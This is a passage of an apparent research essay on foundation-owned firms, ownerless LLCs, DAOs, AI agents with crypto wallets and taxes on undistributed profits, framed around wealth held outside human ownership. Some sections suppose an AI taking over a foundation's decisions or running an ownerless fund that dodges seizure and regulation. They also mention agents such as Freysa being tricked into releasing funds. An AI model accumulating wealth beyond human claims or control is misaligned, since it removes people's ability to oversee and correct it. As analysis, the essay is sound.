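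Taxes help explain why such foundations are more common in northern Europe than elsewhere. Countries there used to tax inheritances and wealth heavily, and founders could avoid some of this tax by giving their shares to a foundation, which also kept the company in one piece. Thomsen and Rose found no continuing tax subsidy for the companies themselves, so taxes are a better explanation for why founders chose foundations than for why the companies survived.

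Limited access to equity can also slow these companies down. Suppose a foundation owns all of a company worth $100 million and must keep at least half the votes. If every share has one vote, the company can sell $100 million of new shares to outsiders. After that, the foundation has to buy half of any further shares. If the foundation's shares carry ten votes each and new shares carry one, the company can raise $1 billion from outsiders before reaching that limit.

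In 2007, Carlsberg's foundation dropped its requirement to own more than half of the company's capital but kept its requirement to hold more than half of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg sold about DKK 30 billion of new shares to help buy part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

Even fast growth wouldn't create many new foundation-owned companies. Investors start ordinary companies hoping to get rich, which they can't do by founding one for a foundation. New foundation-owned companies appear mainly when an owner gives a company to a foundation, and few owners want to do that.

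### The American limit on business holdings

American law discourages such gifts. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 limits how much of a business a private foundation, typically one funded by a single family or company, can own. The foundation and its insiders, such as large donors, their families and the foundation's managers, may together hold up to 20 percent of the voting shares, or 35 percent if unrelated people control the business. A foundation that receives more as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. If it doesn't, it owes a tax of 10 percent of the excess value, and eventually 200 percent if it still doesn't sell. Thomsen and colleagues call this a deliberate barrier and want lawmakers to reconsider such rules.

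Congress wanted to stop founders from taking a tax deduction for a gift while their families kept control of the company. It also worried that foundation-owned businesses would compete unfairly with taxed rivals and distract foundations from charity. Critics at the time complained that these companies could keep their profits and leave charities with little or no income, which is similar to Pueyo's worry about firms that never pay out their profits.

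The rule has several exceptions. A foundation can own a business that directly serves its charitable purpose, or one that gets nearly all its income from passive sources such as rent and dividends. The rule also doesn't apply to schools and other public charities, because they are not private foundations, so a trust for a school can control the chocolate maker Hershey.

Since 2018, a private foundation has also been able to own all of a company, as the Newman's Own Foundation owns the food company started by the actor Paul Newman. The foundation must have received the shares without buying them, and the donor's family can't run the company. The company must also pay the foundation all its profit each year except for a reasonable reserve, so its payout ratio is close to 100 percent.

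### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

The 1969 limit does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not a private foundation. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the net assets of any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this interest into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

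The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 percent of OpenAI in October 2025. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) still gives that figure, along with 27 percent for Microsoft. But OpenAI sold new shares amounting to about 14 percent of the company in March 2026, which would have cut the foundation's stake to about 22 percent if it acquired no more shares. The foundation also appoints the board of OpenAI's business, which Microsoft can't do despite its similar stake.

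Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles the voting trust at Bosch. It only appoints directors, so it would be no richer if Anthropic's value rose tenfold. The gains would go to ordinary shareholders, so the trust doesn't reduce the human share of wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, by contrast, is already outside that share because no person ultimately owns it.

The OpenAI Foundation would have to spend about $8 billion a year if the 5 percent spending rule for private foundations applied to it. It gave away $41 million in 2025, but that year is a poor guide because the foundation began it with only $14 million and OpenAI didn't finish restructuring until October. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million. At that rate of approval,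 it commits about 0.9 percent of its $167 billion in assets each year, a share similar to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's.

The OpenAI Foundation's assets are roughly 0.03 percent of the world's household wealth, so with the same growth gap of 2 percentage points a year, it would need about 400 years to own half of all wealth. More such foundations, or higher returns at AI companies than elsewhere, would shorten that time considerably.

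### If an AI ran the foundation

A charitable purpose can direct money towards people, but it doesn't set the amount or timing. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity. Its board could cite that mission to justify paying for disease research now, or leaving nearly everything invested in OpenAI for a century.

Charitable ownership doesn't always protect employees either. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs during the 2008 financial crisis, although the result was statistically weak. But in September 2025, Novo Nordisk announced 9,000 job cuts and Bosch 13,000.

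Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, nearly all of its foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Even if the two boards had no directors in common, they might provide little independent judgment if both relied on the same AI system for advice.

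If the foundation's directors went further and let an AI system choose the grants, cast the votes and recommend their successors, they would turn $167 billion into AI-held wealth without selling a share or changing the charter. No person has a right to the foundation's income, so its assets are kept from counting as AI-held wealth only by people deciding how to use them. In a company with human shareholders, the owners would still have a claim on the profit after such a handover.

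An AI system might follow the charter more faithfully than directors who have friends at the company would. If it violated the charter, state attorneys general could take the foundation to court, as they can with other charities. They could act most easily if the foundation stopped making grants. But if it kept giving 1 percent of its assets to hospitals every year, they might never have a reason to investigate.

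## Can a company or an AI agent hold wealth with no human owner?

A foundation has no owner, but people sit on its board and a public authority supervises it. Since at least the 1980s, legal scholars have asked whether a company could do without those people too.

### A company that buys itself

In a 1986 book, the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no human owner, a story Reyes (2021) retells in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Rupert Personless and some partners start Personless Corporation to make widgets. The company grows and sells shares to the public, and professional managers take control. It then buys back all its shares, fires its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would hardly change, and that it could still own property, enforce contracts and support political candidates.

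The story leaves out what the shares would cost. Suppose the company earns $10 million a year forever and investors want a return of 8 percent. Its shares are then worth $125 million. If it sells everything it owns to buy them, it has nothing left. If it borrows the $125 million at 8 percent, interest takes the whole $10 million every year and the debt never shrinks. People have swapped their shares for cash and loans, and they still receive everything the company earns.

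If the shareholders sell for only $100 million, interest starts at $8 million a year and the company can use the rest of its profit to repay the loan. After about 21 years it has no debt and no owner. So a company can buy out its human owners only if they sell for too little, or if it later earns more than they expected.

Voting rules are another obstacle to a company owning itself. The economist Katsuhito Iwai explains in *Persons, Things and Corporations* (1999) that many countries prohibited companies from buying their own shares, and that in other countries those shares generally lost their votes. If a company there bought 99 of its 100 shares, the person holding the last one would cast every vote.

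### Companies that own one another

Iwai gets around this by having companies own each other. If companies A and B each hold a majority of the other's shares, no person can outvote them. Some laws block this simple version. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, B can't vote its shares in A if A controls a majority of B's votes. French law prohibited a company from owning shares in another company that held more than 10 percent of the first company's shares.

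But twelve companies could stay under such limits and still own a majority of each other's shares. If each holds 5 percent of every other, the group owns 11 × 5 = 55 percent of each company. With stakes of 1 percent, 52 companies would be enough for a majority. Iwai concluded that it was practically impossible to stop companies from becoming their own owners in this way.

The group has taken the votes, but it has not taken the wealth. Suppose each of the twelve companies has $100 million of assets besides its shares in the others. If V is the total value of one company's shares, then

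V = 100 + 0.55·V, so V = $222 million.

The public's 45 percent is worth $100 million, the full value of the underlying assets. When the companies pay dividends, 45 cents of each dollar go directly to the public. The other 55 cents go to companies in the group, which can pay them out in turn. People lose their wealth only if the companies permanently stop paying dividends, or if the group buys the public's shares for less than they are worth. Iwai's companies are therefore an extreme case of weak shareholder control.

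Japan came closest to this arrangement. Iwai wrote that Japanese managers mainly wanted to maintain and enlarge the company, while Americans expected companies to serve their shareholders. According to VoxEU, many people thought Japanese cross-shareholdings, in which companies own stakes in each other, protected managers from takeovers, and the belief that they contributed to low growth and investment led to reforms. Companies then reduced these mutual stakes but replaced them with one-way stakes. A reputation for slow growth is weak evidence, since Japan's economy had many other problems, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from Pueyo's argument.

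### A company with no members

A newer kind of company offers a shorter route. A limited liability company, or LLC, has members instead of shareholders, and a private contract called an operating agreement sets most of its rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could run an LLC that had no members at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

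1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it runs on, to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the LLC without members.

The software still isn't a legal person, but the LLC is, so it can buy a house or sue a customer. The founder has given the LLC its first assets, which is how ownerless capital would get its first stake.

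In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed the fourth step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so Scherer argued that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also thought courts would reject the result as absurd.

Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's operative provisions. New York's own statute describes situations in which an LLC temporarily survives without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding any. The model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Dissolution only starts the process of closing the company, which can take years.

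These replies have strong support in the wording of the law, but lawmakers allowed memberless LLCs for a modest purpose, which was to let lawyers register companies in advance and keep them until a client needed one. A judge who faced a rich company run by software might well decide that the legislature never meant to permit such a company.

Bayern doubts that judges would have a good reason to step in. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Returning the house to the seller would be unfair to the LLC, and the neighbors have suffered no legal wrong. This argument depends on the robot being harmless. If the LLC had defrauded people or owned a tenth of the city, many plaintiffs would have a claim.

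Even if Bayern is wrong about the fourth step, a founder could get almost the same result with members who have no power. Two LLCs could become each other's only member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. Only a single state would need to allow these arrangements, because American states generally let the state where a company is registered govern its internal affairs.

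In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that Bayern's method worked but warned that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting its premises. Bayern answers that the state can still regulate, sue or dissolve a company that has no members. That is true when the state knows the company has none, but it may not know, because operating agreements are usually private and, as Bayern admits, a founder could lie about who the members are.

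A company without members may still owe people money. North Carolina's statute distinguishes members from people who hold only an economic interest, so a founder could give ten thousand people a right to the profits but no vote. Such a company's assets would not count as AI-held wealth, because people would have a right to income from them.

### Decentralized autonomous organizations

Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, were supposed to operate without even the state's paperwork. A DAO keeps its money, called its treasury, on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. A program on the blockchain controls the treasury. People who hold the DAO's tokens can propose a payment and vote on it, usually with one vote per token. If the proposal passes, the program makes the payment without needing approval from a bank or a director.

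The first famous example, The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016. An attacker used a flaw in its code to drain roughly a third of the money. Most of the people who ran the underlying blockchain, Ethereum, then agreed to rewrite the record and give the money back, so the code had controlled the treasury only as long as enough people accepted the outcome.

Control of a DAO usually rests with a few large token holders. The analytics company Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs in *Dissecting the DAO* (2022) and found that in several of them, fewer than 1 percent of holders had 90 percent of the voting power. Low turnout gives large holders even more power. In July 2024, a group of investors in the lending service Compound won a vote to move about $24 million from its treasury into a fund the group had designed. The vote was 682,000 to 634,000, out of 10 million tokens. The group gave up the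 plan after protests, but the vote showed that anyone who buys enough tokens can direct the money.

Treasury totals overstate how much DAOs could spend, because many DAOs hold mostly their own tokens. In 2020, the exchange Uniswap reserved 430 million of its 1 billion tokens for its treasury. At $10 each, those tokens would be worth $4.3 billion, but selling even a small part of them quickly would push the price down.

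A DAO that registers nowhere can expose its members to lawsuits. The founders of a trading platform transferred control of it to a group of token holders, later called Ooki DAO, partly hoping to escape regulation. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for illegal trading and delivered the papers through the help chat on its website. Nobody defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 a federal judge ruled against it by default, ordering it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

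The judge treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, which can be sued as a person. The commission counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. In a separate case about a theft from the same project, another judge let customers argue that the token holders were partners, who can each be liable for all of a partnership's debts. So if a DAO has no legal form, a court may hold the people behind it responsible.

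Wyoming protects those people by letting DAOs register as LLCs under a 2021 statute. As first enacted, the statute required that people be able to update the code of any DAO managed by an algorithm, and it dissolved any DAO that did nothing for a year. A 2024 statute created a nonprofit version for groups of at least 100 members. This version can run a business and pay members for their work, but it can't pay them dividends, so it is much like a foundation in which every member has a vote. Wyoming therefore gives legal protection to treasuries that pay no dividends, but the DAOs that hold them still have members.

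### AI agents with wallets

The software in a DAO follows fixed rules, but an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could choose its own investments. It would need no bank account, because whoever knows the wallet's secret key can spend the money. Bayern suggested in a 2014 essay that Bitcoin could produce "independently wealthy software".

The best-known candidate is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, released on social media in 2024. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, a stranger created a joke cryptocurrency based on the bot's posts, and people sent some of it to the bot's wallet. The currency's total value briefly passed $1 billion, and on paper the wallet was worth more than $1 million.

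Ayrey controlled the wallet of the bot that newspapers called a millionaire, and later set up a nonprofit to look after the assets. Most of the money came from gifts and speculation. Strangers had a reason to give because a mention from the bot could raise the price of the currency they held. The bot's income is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI agent could support itself by selling something useful.

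Other agents that controlled money lost it to people who tricked them or broke into the systems around them. In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa told it never to release its funds and charged the public for each attempt to get it to do so. The sender of the 482nd message succeeded and won about $47,000. In March 2025, an attacker got into the control panel of aixbt, an agent that commented on cryptocurrencies, and made it send out about $106,000.

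In a small contest in late 2025, the company Nof1 gave six leading AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit and four lost money, and together they finished with roughly $43,000 of the original $60,000. The contest is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the results of two weeks of risky trading are mostly luck and those models are now a year old.

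Agents now manage ordinary businesses too. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. But the law doesn't recognize Luna as a person, so the shop's earnings belong to someone else.

### What American law says in late 2026

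Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count 12 states that have considered bills against legal personhood for AI since 2022. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have enacted them. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person", according to LegiList's summary in *SB 837*.

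More states may pass such laws. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Kentucky legislator announced a proposal in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further than the enacted laws by listing things an AI can't do, including owning property and holding corporate office.

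None of this clearly stops an AI from running a company. Alexander and Caviola point out that the enacted laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. According to the official summary of Missouri's bill, *HB 1746*, a "person" still includes any entity that state law recognizes as one, as long as it isn't an AI system, so an LLC still counts. In Bayern's scheme, the LLC owns the property and its operating agreement tells it to follow the software's decisions, so the software holds no office.

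Delaware is considering the opposite approach. A draft bill of June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its legal manager. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, presented the idea to the public in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026).

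PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that the company could own property, make commitments and sue in its own name, but only within a test program that a state committee supervises. It would need one member, a person or an organization, to keep enough capital in it. A member who failed to do so, or used the company for fraud, would lose limited liability.

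If the single member is a person, the company's wealth is still human wealth. But the member can be an organization, and the summary includes no condition on who owns that organization, so the member could be a foundation that spends nothing.

The bill was still a draft in mid-November, and passing it would take three fifths of each chamber. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that in October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it.

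The requirement to hold enough capital may be hard to enforce. The economist Claudio Zucca argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many with little money in each (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If a business with $10 million splits into 1,000 companies with $10,000 each, someone who loses $1 million because of one of them can recover at most 1 percent of it. Many of the companies may also run on the same AI model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

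Some scholars want to let AI systems own property so that they can be held accountable. Alexander and Caviola cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI that can own things and sign contracts has something to lose when it breaks the law. Alexander and Caviola also warn that an AI could use the same rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. Fines deter an AI only if they are large compared with what it owns, and an AI that reinvests everything would find a fixed fine easier to pay every year.

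In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject personhood for AI and devote part of the paper to "machine corporations". Among other measures, they recommend control by natural persons and a registration system. Such rules would cover Bayern's LLC, which a ban on AI personhood probably would not.

### Ownership and control

The arrangements in this section differ in who legally owns the money, who can move it, and whether people have a right to the income:

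| Arrangement | Legal owner of the money | Who can move it | Do people have a right to the income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwai's twelve companies | The companies | Their managers | Yes, through the public's shares |
| DAO with voting tokens | The DAO or its members | Holders who win a vote | Often, if they vote for it |
| Truth Terminal's wallet | Ayrey, later a nonprofit | Ayrey | Yes, until the transfer to the nonprofit |
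| Delaware's proposed company | The company, which has one member | The AI agent | Yes, if people ultimately own the member |
| LLC without members | The LLC | The software | No, unless the founder grants one |

Only the last arrangement fits the definition of AI-held wealth without further assumptions. An AI could also control money that legally belongs to a person, for example by hiding the key to a crypto wallet. The owner would still have a right to the money but couldn't reach it until a court or a hacker recovered the key.

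### What an ownerless fund would need

Suppose a founder puts $1 million into an LLC without members and instructs its software to reinvest everything. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, the LLC would hold about $11.5 million after fifty years. It would have to meet four conditions to reach that amount.

An LLC with no human owner has to file reports, pay fees and answer lawsuits for decades if it is to keep holding wealth. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer to defend the company, because a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit can lose by default, as Ooki DAO did. The legislature could also close the gap in the statute that allows such an LLC, and could do so at any time.

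The fund needs enforceable contracts and people willing to sign them. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it, so a fund that reports that nobody controls it may not get one. The fund could hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but a crypto wallet can't by itself hold title to a factory or an office building, and assets like these make up most of the world's capital.

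Computing power costs money every year, however small the fund is. If the AI costs $20,000 a year to run, a fund that earns 5 percent needs $400,000 to stay the same size. With $1 million, the fund would grow by 3 percent in the first year instead of 5. A simple rule, such as buying every listed share in proportion to its value, would cost almost nothing to run but couldn't respond to a lawsuit or a new tax. A smarter AI could respond, but someone would have to keep supplying it with computers, and that person could switch it off.

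Protection from seizure may be the hardest condition to meet. Thieves, creditors, tax authorities and legislatures all have reasons to take money that no person will defend. A fund with a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything has a 36 percent chance of lasting fifty years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a hundred. If there are many such funds and their losses are independent, their combined wealth grows about 2 percentage points a year more slowly. When the lost money goes back to people who save it, the effect is the same as a 2 percent annual levy. The losses would not be independent if the funds all ran on the same AI model, because a single flaw could empty them all at once.

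## Do taxes on undistributed profits make firms pay out?

A government that wants companies to pay out more of their profit can tax the part they keep. The United States tried this in the 1930s, and Taiwan and South Korea have tried it more recently. Estonia does the reverse and taxes only what companies pay out.

### A dollar kept and a dollar paid out

Ordinary taxes tend to favor retaining profit. An American company that earns an extra dollar has 79 cents left after corporate tax at 21 percent. If it pays this as a dividend, a rich shareholder owes 20 percent and keeps 63.2 cents. If it retains the 79 cents and her shares rise by the same amount, she can sell some, pay 20 percent tax on the capital gain, and again keep 63.2 cents.

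But she doesn't have to sell yet. Suppose money earns 6 percent a year after corporate tax, inside the company or elsewhere, and she wants to spend it in 20 years. If she invests the dividend in other shares and then sells them, she has $1.75 after tax, compared with $2.03 if the company retains the money.

A 20 percent tax on retained profit would leave the company 63.2 cents to invest, and she would end up with $1.62, so she would now prefer the dividend. She would prefer it at any tax rate above about 14 percent.

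The result depends on how much the company's projects earn. If the company can earn 10 percent while she can earn only 6 percent elsewhere, retention gives her $3.40 even after the 20 percent tax. The tax therefore pushes companies with mediocre projects, where managers are most likely to waste free cash flow, to pay out cash. It has much less effect on the fast-growing companies in Pueyo's argument.

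### Roosevelt's tax

The law professor Steven Bank, in *Tax, Corporate Governance, and Norms*, traces the American tax to a 1932 memorandum by Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, who blamed the Depression partly on "corporate hoarding". Roosevelt proposed the tax to Congress only in March 1936, when his budget was $620 million short. He argued that it would treat all business owners alike and stop rich shareholders from avoiding personal income tax by leaving profits in their companies, but he didn't mention restraining managers.

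Roosevelt wanted the new tax to replace the corporate income tax. The House of Representatives approved rates of up to 42.5 percent, while the Senate wanted a flat 7 percent on top of the existing tax. The final law kept the corporate income tax and added a surtax that rose with the fraction of profit a company retained:

| Part of profit retained | Surtax on that part |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% |
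| 10–20% | 12% |
| 20–40% | 17% |
| 40–60% | 22% |
| Above 60% | 27% |

A company that kept half its profit owed 7.5 percent of its total profit in tax, and one that kept everything owed 20.5 percent. Businesses at the time considered it prudent to keep 30 to 50 cents of each dollar of profit, so a typical company owed fairly little.

Managers fought the tax anyway. Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, wrote to shareholders that government interference with retained profits would be "little short of a catastrophe". The owner of the New York Giants baseball team complained that he couldn't save up to buy star players. When a recession began in 1937, business groups blamed the tax, although some economists disputed this. Congress cut the rate to 2.5 percent in 1938 and let the tax expire after 1939. The National Association of Manufacturers spent nearly $1 million a year on the campaign,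 according to a Senate committee.

Bank contrasts this campaign with the mild reaction to a 1934 law that restricted tax-free mergers. Mergers already needed shareholders' approval, but directors had always decided on dividends. Bank concludes that tax law can reinforce an accepted business practice more easily than change one. A new tax on AI companies that have never paid a dividend would be an attempt to change an accepted practice.

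### What the tax did to companies

The tax raised payouts while it lasted. Bank cites George Lent, who in a 1948 study credited it with increasing dividends by a third.

William Christie and Vikram Nanda found in *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax of 1936 and 1937* (1994) that share prices rose on average when Roosevelt unexpectedly announced the tax, and rose more at companies with low payouts. This suggests that investors expected managers to waste the profits they kept. The average rise is weak evidence, because Roosevelt proposed abolishing the corporate income tax in the same message. The larger gains at low-payout companies are more persuasive, because those companies had the most to lose from the tax.

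In *Internal Finance and Investment* (1995), Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard reasoned that a company would pay a high surtax only if raising outside money would have cost it even more. Bank reports that, by their count, 17 to 23 percent of small and medium-sized companies paid a rate of 22 percent or more on their last dollar of retained profit. Under the final schedule, a company paid that rate only if it kept over 40 percent of its profit. Investment depended on cash flow only at the companies with high surtax rates.

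So the tax probably hurt some growing companies that had no cheap substitute for retained profit, as its opponents had warned. Some managers may also have paid the tax to keep control of the cash. The two studies are compatible, because the same tax can force wasteful companies to pay out and leave others without enough money for good projects.

### The tax that remains

The United States still has a narrower version, the accumulated earnings tax. According to *Certain Technical Issues* (2023), an IRS manual for tax examiners, the rate is 20 percent, and a company owes the tax only if it kept more profit than its business reasonably needs and did so to help its shareholders avoid income tax.

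Companies can easily justify keeping profit for growth. The manual lists expansion, the purchase of other businesses, debt repayment and reserves against lawsuits as reasonable needs. It also states that a company never has to borrow, so it may pay for its entire expansion out of retained earnings.

A company usually starts with the Bardahl formula, named after a 1965 court case, to show how much cash it needs for daily operations. The formula multiplies a year's operating costs by the fraction of a year that one business cycle takes, from producing goods to collecting customers' payments. A company with $120 million of annual costs and a 73-day cycle needs $24 million in cash.

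A company that accumulates more than it needs for one operating cycle must have specific plans for the excess. The Tax Adviser's *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax?* (2022) gives the example of a company with $100 of accumulated earnings. It needs $25 for one cycle, will pay $40 in dividends and has budgeted $35 for acquisitions it is already investigating, so it can account for all of the money. The article recommends writing such plans down before an examiner asks for them.

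Even a company that keeps too much cash can escape the tax. *Technalysis Corp. v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 1993) involved a computer programming company with about 1,500 shareholders. At the end of 1988 it had accumulated $7.1 million, while its needs under the Bardahl formula were $3.6 million. The judge allowed another $1.05 million for the wages of programmers between contracts but still found that the company had kept too much. It didn't owe the tax, because the judge decided that it hadn't kept the money to save its shareholders tax. Its president disliked debt and risk, and it paid dividends of about 30 percent of earnings when most computer companies paid none.

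Congress made clear in 1984 that companies with many shareholders are not exempt from the accumulated earnings tax. But the tax applies only to companies used to help shareholders avoid income tax, and that purpose is hard to show for a large public company. Its shareholders include pension funds that pay no tax on dividends, and its directors rarely know how much tax the other shareholders owe. Companies that spend more on data centers than their operations bring in can also plausibly argue that they need to keep all their profits.

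An ownerless company might escape the tax more simply. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Corporations Improperly Accumulating Surplus* (2009), covers a company that accumulates profit to avoid income tax "with respect to its shareholders", and an ownerless company has no shareholders whose tax it could avoid. The statute also exempts charities and other tax-exempt bodies, so it would not apply to a foundation that reinvests its income.

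### Taiwan and South Korea

Since 1998, Taiwan has charged companies a surtax on profit they don't distribute, whatever their purpose in keeping it. The rate was 10 percent until 2018 and 5 percent afterwards. The 1998 reform also gave shareholders credit for tax the company had already paid, which made dividends more attractive, so any rise in payouts after 1998 can't be attributed to the surtax alone.

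Taiwan's surtax on undistributed profits has not stopped large companies from retaining most of their profit. The chip maker TSMC earned NT$45.25 a share in 2024 and declared dividends of NT$17, so it kept more than 60 percent. Taiwan now lets companies deduct what they invest in buildings, equipment or technology from the profits subject to the surtax, which removes much of its effect on growing companies.

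South Korea's 2015 tax on hoarded corporate income had the same exemption from the start. The tax applied to large companies and members of big business groups. Under the main formula, a company owed 10 percent of any amount by which its investment, wage increases and dividends together fell short of 80 percent of its income. A company that earned 100 billion won, invested 50 billion, raised wages by 2 billion and paid 8 billion in dividends fell short by 20 billion and owed 2 billion. If it had invested 80 billion, it would have owed nothing, even with no wage increases or dividends.

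In the first year of South Korea's tax on undistributed profits, investment made up roughly 70 percent of the spending that companies counted to reduce the tax, dividends about a quarter, and wage increases less than 5 percent. Much of that investment would have happened without the tax. Critics objected that dividends went largely to foreign and wealthy shareholders. When South Korea replaced the tax in 2018, it no longer let companies count dividends.

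### Taxing only what leaves the firm

Estonia has taxed company profits only on distribution since 2000. A company that earns €100 and reinvests it owes nothing. If it distributes the €100 instead, it pays €22 in tax at the current rate and shareholders get €78. Jaan Masso, Jaanika Meriküll and Priit Vahter compared Estonian companies with Latvian and Lithuanian ones in *Gross Profit Taxation Versus Distributed Profit Taxation and Firm Performance* (2011). They found that after the reform, Estonian companies held more cash, used less debt and showed signs of investing more.

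Chile's experience was similar. *Taxes and Growth in a Financially Underdeveloped Country* links a cut in Chile's tax on retained profits to an investment boom, with larger increases in industries that depend on outside finance. The study's comparisons between individual firms gave only weak evidence for this link.

Estonia taxes a company's profits only when the company distributes them, so an ordinary company pays once its owners want their money. A company that never distributes anything can postpone the tax forever, which would suit AI-held wealth very well.

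### When the tax on dividends falls

The clearest recent evidence that payouts respond to tax comes from 2003, when the United States cut the top federal rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent. *Dividend Taxation and Corporate Governance* (2020) defends the cut as a way to press companies to pay out more cash. Dividends rose by about 20 percent, as existing payers increased them and other companies started paying. The response came from companies with low expected growth and was strongest where executives or large taxable investors owned many shares.

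In *Four Facts about Dividend Payouts and the 2003 Tax Cut* (2013), Jesse Edgerton questioned how much of the rise in dividends the tax cut caused. Profits were rising fast at the time, and real estate trusts also raised their dividends, although most of those dividends didn't qualify for the lower rate.

In *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (2015), Danny Yagan tested whether the 2003 dividend tax cut affected investment. He compared ordinary corporations with similar S corporations, which gained nothing from the cut because their owners pay tax on the profits directly. Payouts rose at the ordinary corporations, but investment and wages did not change relative to the S corporations. Companies can therefore pay out more without investing less, at least when they have spare cash or can raise new money easily.

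Executives who owned shares had a personal reason to pay dividends once the dividend tax fell. An AI manager with no shares wouldn't have that reason, so its owners would have to instruct it to respond to tax changes.

### Would it slow AI-held wealth?

A tax that makes companies pay out their profits raises the human share of wealth only if the money reaches people and they save it. If a company pays its profit to a foundation that never spends, it avoids the tax but no person receives the money. In Iwai's group of twelve companies, 55 cents of every dollar of dividends would go to the other companies.

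American lawmakers have dealt with part of this problem before. Bank notes that in 1935 and 1936 they reduced the deduction for dividends that one company receives from another, first from 100 to 90 percent and then to 85. The accumulated earnings tax disallows that deduction, so a company that keeps the dividends it receives must count them in full. A tax aimed at AI-held wealth would have to go further and give no credit for a payment until a person received it.

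An ownerless company has nobody to pay, so it would owe the tax every year, which could help people more than a payout. If the company earns 10 percent on its capital, a 20 percent tax on retained profit takes 2 percent of its capital a year. Suppose people earn the same return, spend 3 percent of their wealth a year and save all the tax revenue. By the levy formula, their share of total wealth would settle at two thirds. With returns of 30 percent, the tax would take 6 percent of the company's capital a year, more than the 3 percent of their wealth that people spend, and the human share would rise towards 100 percent.

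But an exemption for investment would undo this. Pueyo's firms grow by building more capital, and taxes like South Korea's penalize only firms that hoard cash. Such a tax could even speed up an AI firm's expansion, because the firm could avoid the tax by spending its cash on another data center.

Firms can also keep profit in another country. Before 2018, the United States taxed much of its companies' foreign profit only when they brought it home, so they left large sums abroad. In 2004, Congress temporarily lowered the tax on profit brought home. Dhammika Dharmapala, Fritz Foley and Kristin Forbes found in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (2011) that each extra dollar companies brought back raised payouts to shareholders by 60 to 92 cents and did not increase domestic investment. An AI-run company without shareholders would have no such payouts to make and could leave its profit abroad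 indefinitely.

A tax on capital itself is harder to avoid by moving money between companies. The table compares the tax bill of a firm with $1,000 million of capital and $100 million of profit:

| What the firm does with its profit | 20% tax on retained profit | Same tax, investment exempt | 2% tax on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds cash | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Builds data centers | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
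| Pays another AI-held company | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Pays people | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

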